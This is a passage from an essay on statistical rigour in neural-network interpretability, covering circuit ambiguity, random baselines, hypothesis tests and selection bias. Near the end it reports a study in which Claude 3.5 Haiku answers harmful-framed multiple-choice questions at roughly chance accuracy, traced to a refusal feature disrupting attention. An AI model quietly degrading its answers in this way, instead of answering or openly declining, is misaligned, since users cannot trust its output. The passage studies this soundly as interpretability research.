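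When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't narrow them down to one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these toy networks. But they are also far larger, and nobody can list all of their subcircuits to check.

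### Interventions that separate two explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of the problem. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs

Y = A OR B

If a researcher sets B to 0, the output is still X, so the circuit {A} reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. The circuits {B} and {A, B} do too. Preferring small circuits makes the problem worse, because the researcher would then reject {A, B}, the only complete description, and be left with a tie between {A} and {B}.

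To distinguish between the circuits, the researcher turns on a node that would normally be off. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0, which rules out {B}. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way.

The Dallas prompt may work like this, with the path through Texas as A and the memorised shortcut as B. The California swap tested A in this way, but testing B would require a similar experiment on the shortcut's own features.

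Not every intervention can break a tie. Experiments from 2026 on an XOR network with only two neurons in each hidden layer compared two subcircuits that tests of inputs and outputs had failed to separate clearly. The experimenters changed a neuron's value either inside the subcircuit, making the same change in the subcircuit and the full network, or outside it, where the change shouldn't matter. They used both normal and extreme values:

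| Where they intervened | Normal values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | One subcircuit tracked the network slightly better | Most subcircuits passed |
| Outside the subcircuit | Both passed | Every subcircuit failed |

Only one of the four conditions favoured either subcircuit. Extreme values inside the subcircuit probably pushed the neurons to the flat end of their activation function, where every subcircuit behaves alike. Extreme values outside it disrupted the answer regardless of which subcircuit was being tested. This is another reason to be wary of strong steering in a language model, since an intervention can't distinguish between explanations if they all pass or all fail.

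A further test swapped the activity of a whole subcircuit between two inputs. It favoured the same subcircuit more clearly than before, but versions with the same neurons and different connections still scored the same.

### Different circuits may not be rivals

Two circuits can also look like competing explanations even when they describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and ran each extraction three times.

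The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but these differences don't show that the models used two mechanisms. The connections found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions also gave different circuits with the same function when the tokens were equally common.

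If a test can't detect two mechanisms, its failure to find them is little evidence that there is only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. Their method detected the difference in those six. A claim that two attribution graphs show the same mechanism should come with a similar check on a pair of prompts known to require different mechanisms.

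They also found that circuits scored up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the connections in the circuit. This distinction also matters for attribution graphs, because ablating a feature removes all of its effects at once. A large change in the answer therefore supports the feature's importance, but not the particular edges drawn from it.

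### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance some seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar cases in which methods produce explanations of networks whose weights are still random. For example, sparse autoencoders have found interpretable-looking features in untrained transformers, and transcoders probably would too.

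The paper's own experiments use linear probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers can still carry the information, because much of it is present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

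The same could happen in an attribution graph. A feature that fires on the word "Dallas" may reflect only the word itself, so finding one is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. It would be much more surprising to find a "Texas" feature in a random network that passes the label test described earlier, including the near misses.

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which has an error and a margin of uncertainty. Researchers first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

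L(e) = E[D(q(model), S_e(q))]

Here q is a question drawn from the chosen set, q(model) is the true answer, S_e(q) is the answer the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference between them. For an attribution graph, one question might be how much the Texas features' activations fall when a researcher ablates the Dallas features. If several graphs have the same error, the researcher should report all of them.

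Researchers could still choose questions that favour the graph they like. The proposal only makes that choice visible, so that others can add harder questions. If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but not increase it.

### Baselines for an attribution graph

Four controls are especially useful for attribution graphs, and each addresses a different doubt:

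| Control | What it helps to find out | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, matched for activation and layer | Whether other features would have had the same effect | Drawing from the whole dictionary, where nearly every feature is inactive on the prompt |
| Shuffled edges | Whether the connections predict more than the strength of each feature does | Creating edges that run backwards through the layers |
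| A randomly initialised model | Whether the method finds similar structure where there is nothing to find | Reusing the trained model's transcoder instead of training a new one |
| A transcoder retrained from another seed | Whether the explanation depends on an accident of training | Comparing individual features instead of the steps they represent |

Matched random features are the natural baseline for steering. Suppose steering the Texas group at −4 lowers the probability of "Austin" by 40 percentage points. The researcher randomly draws 99 other groups of the same size, active at the same layers and tokens, and steers them with equal strength. Strength is best matched by the length of the change each feature makes to the residual stream, because two features with the same activation can have decoder vectors of different lengths.

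If k of the B random groups have at least as large an effect as the Texas group, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 2 such groups out of 99, p is 0.03. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random groups, so it takes at least 20 groups to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A low p-value shows that the Texas features matter more than arbitrary ones, but the features in a rival explanation would matter too. To test the path through Texas against the shortcut, the researcher has to compare the Texas features with those the shortcut would use.

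Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between influence in their graphs and the effects of ablation. Some features may be so strong that ablating them changes almost everything downstream. To check how much of the correlation this explains, a researcher could shuffle the targets of each feature's edges, keep the edges' strengths, and recompute influence. This largely preserves the differences in strength between features. If the correlation were still 0.60 after shuffling, the particular connections would add little. A correlation near zero would be much better evidence for them.

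A random model has no correct answer to explain, so the comparison has to use another measure, such as the replacement score or the share of features that pass a label test. Training a transcoder for a random model also takes a lot of compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests controls that need less compute, such as randomising the weights of a single block or rotating the vectors at one layer.

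### Testing a circuit against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned such comparisons into formal tests for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
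- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than an irrelevant connection added at random.

Two circuits that Tracr had compiled from programs passed all three tests. A small transformer's circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The well-known GPT-2 circuits for greater-than comparisons and for choosing between two names passed none of the tests. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful.

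Their more lenient sufficiency test compares the circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit passes if the test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that it is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. By the binomial distribution, this means it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. Both GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% of the size of the full model. A circuit can therefore be much better than chance even if it fails every strict test.

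Shi and colleagues knocked out circuits by replacing their activations with values from altered prompts. Knocking out the entire model this way did less damage than knocking out just one of the GPT-2 circuits. They conclude that knockout damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

These tests need some changes before they apply to attribution graphs. Random paths should run through features that are active on the prompt, with the same number of features at each layer as the real graph. The researcher also has to decide how to handle the error nodes. Keeping them in both the real and random graphs is fair, but if they account for most of the model's output, every graph will score well and the test will do little to distinguish the real graph from the random ones.

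Shi and colleagues average over a dataset, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt. A researcher could apply a fixed rule for finding features to each prompt in a family, as in the held-out tests described earlier, and treat the resulting graphs as one candidate. The researcher would also need to measure success by how closely the predicted changes in intermediate features match the observed ones, instead of by the final answer.

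Testing every edge also creates the dead salmon's problem, because with many tests some edges can pass by chance. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 50 edges, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001. With the p-value formula above, reaching that threshold takes at least 999 random draws per edge. It is more practical to choose the three or four edges that the explanation depends on, and to test only those, provided the choice is made before any tests are run.

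### What published successes show

Random baselines can't correct for the choice of which graphs to publish. Lindsey and colleagues' case studies come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which their graphs were satisfying. They describe these cases as existence proofs and acknowledge that the sample is biased. Each case supported by intervention experiments is evidence that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but the collection can't show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such mechanisms or how likely a new graph is to be right.

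A satisfying graph may not be faithful. Suppose that out of 100 graphs, 20 are faithful and readable, and another 5 suggest a neat but false story. A researcher who keeps only the satisfying graphs will have 25, and a fifth of those will be wrong, even though only 5% of all the graphs were misleading.

Interventions can catch these errors if their results don't influence which cases and labels the researchers choose. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, and tried to choose their case studies before running any interventions, which makes the successful results more convincing. Readers could judge the method better if papers listed every prompt the researchers tried, including those where the graph was unreadable or its predictions failed.

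We also can't assume that the unsuccessful three quarters of cases resemble the rest. Graphs are easier to read when attention and error nodes play a small part, so the published cases probably over-represent behaviours where this is true.

### How much 20 prompts can show

Suppose that a researcher tests a prediction on 20 new prompts and it holds on 18 of them. The success rate is 90%, but with so few prompts the true rate could be quite different. The simplest formula for a 95% range gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

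(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the range is about 70% to 97%, so the mechanism could still fail on about 30% of the prompts in the family.

Even that range assumes the prompts are independent. If the 20 prompts are four wordings for each of five states, they contain less information than prompts about 20 different states would. If both failures involve the same state, counting states instead of prompts gives four successes out of five, and a range of 38% to 96%.

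The range also assumes that the prompts were held out, so that they played no part in forming the claim.

### Eliminating rivals: harmful multiple-choice questions

Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates* describes an unusually clear attempt to rule out rival explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions in a set with two options per question. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm.

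One possibility is that the harmful statement would confuse any language model. But the base model, which hadn't yet had the later training that turns it into an assistant, still scored 100% with the harmful statements. The researchers then considered three explanations, each of which predicts something different inside the model:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer recognises the right answer | "Correct answer" features are more active on the wrong option | They were still more active on the right option in 93% of cases |
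| A later step reverses the choice | Attention heads still select the right option | The heads often attended more to the wrong one |
| Refusal features interfere with attention | Suppressing them restores the right answer | Suppressing one feature raised accuracy to 93% |

The feature in the last row normally fires when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing it had the same effect when limited to where a subset of middle-layer attention heads use it to decide where to attend. This narrower experiment is useful because suppressing the feature everywhere might have worked in another way, such as by making the model less cautious in general.

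The intervention also restored an ability, raising accuracy on two-option questions from about 50% to 93%. Strong steering can easily destroy an answer, but random damage would be unlikely to produce such a gain. Steering other features equally hard, especially others related to refusal, would still be a useful control.

The researchers also checked whether the refusal feature suppressed attention by interacting with the "correct answer" features. They found almost no such interaction, but the refusal feature did interact with "harm detection" features. In a typical attention head that selects answers, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. If the values followed a normal distribution, about three in every 10,000 pairs would be at least that far below the average. The researchers noticed the refusal feature because its interactions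 stood out, so the steering result is better evidence than this extreme value.

An accuracy of 48.1% on two-option questions is also close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the model were reliably picking the wrong answer to thwart the user, accuracy should be far lower. The result fits better with Anthropic's finding that the harmful statement leaves the two options with similar attention scores.

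An accuracy of 93% means about 120 of the 129 questions, which gives a Wilson interval of 87% to 96%. But the researchers found the feature using the same dataset, so the interval may be too optimistic for new questions. It is also worth checking whether the 7% of questions that steering didn't fix are the same 7% on which the "correct answer" features favoured the wrong option. If so, the first explanation may be right for those questions.

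The harm detection features fit the explanation less well. Suppressing the main one on the right answer should have restored accuracy but didn't do so consistently, whereas amplifying it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may spread harm detection over many features and layers. They also found that error components interact with the refusal feature, so part of the mechanism may lie outside the features they could examine.
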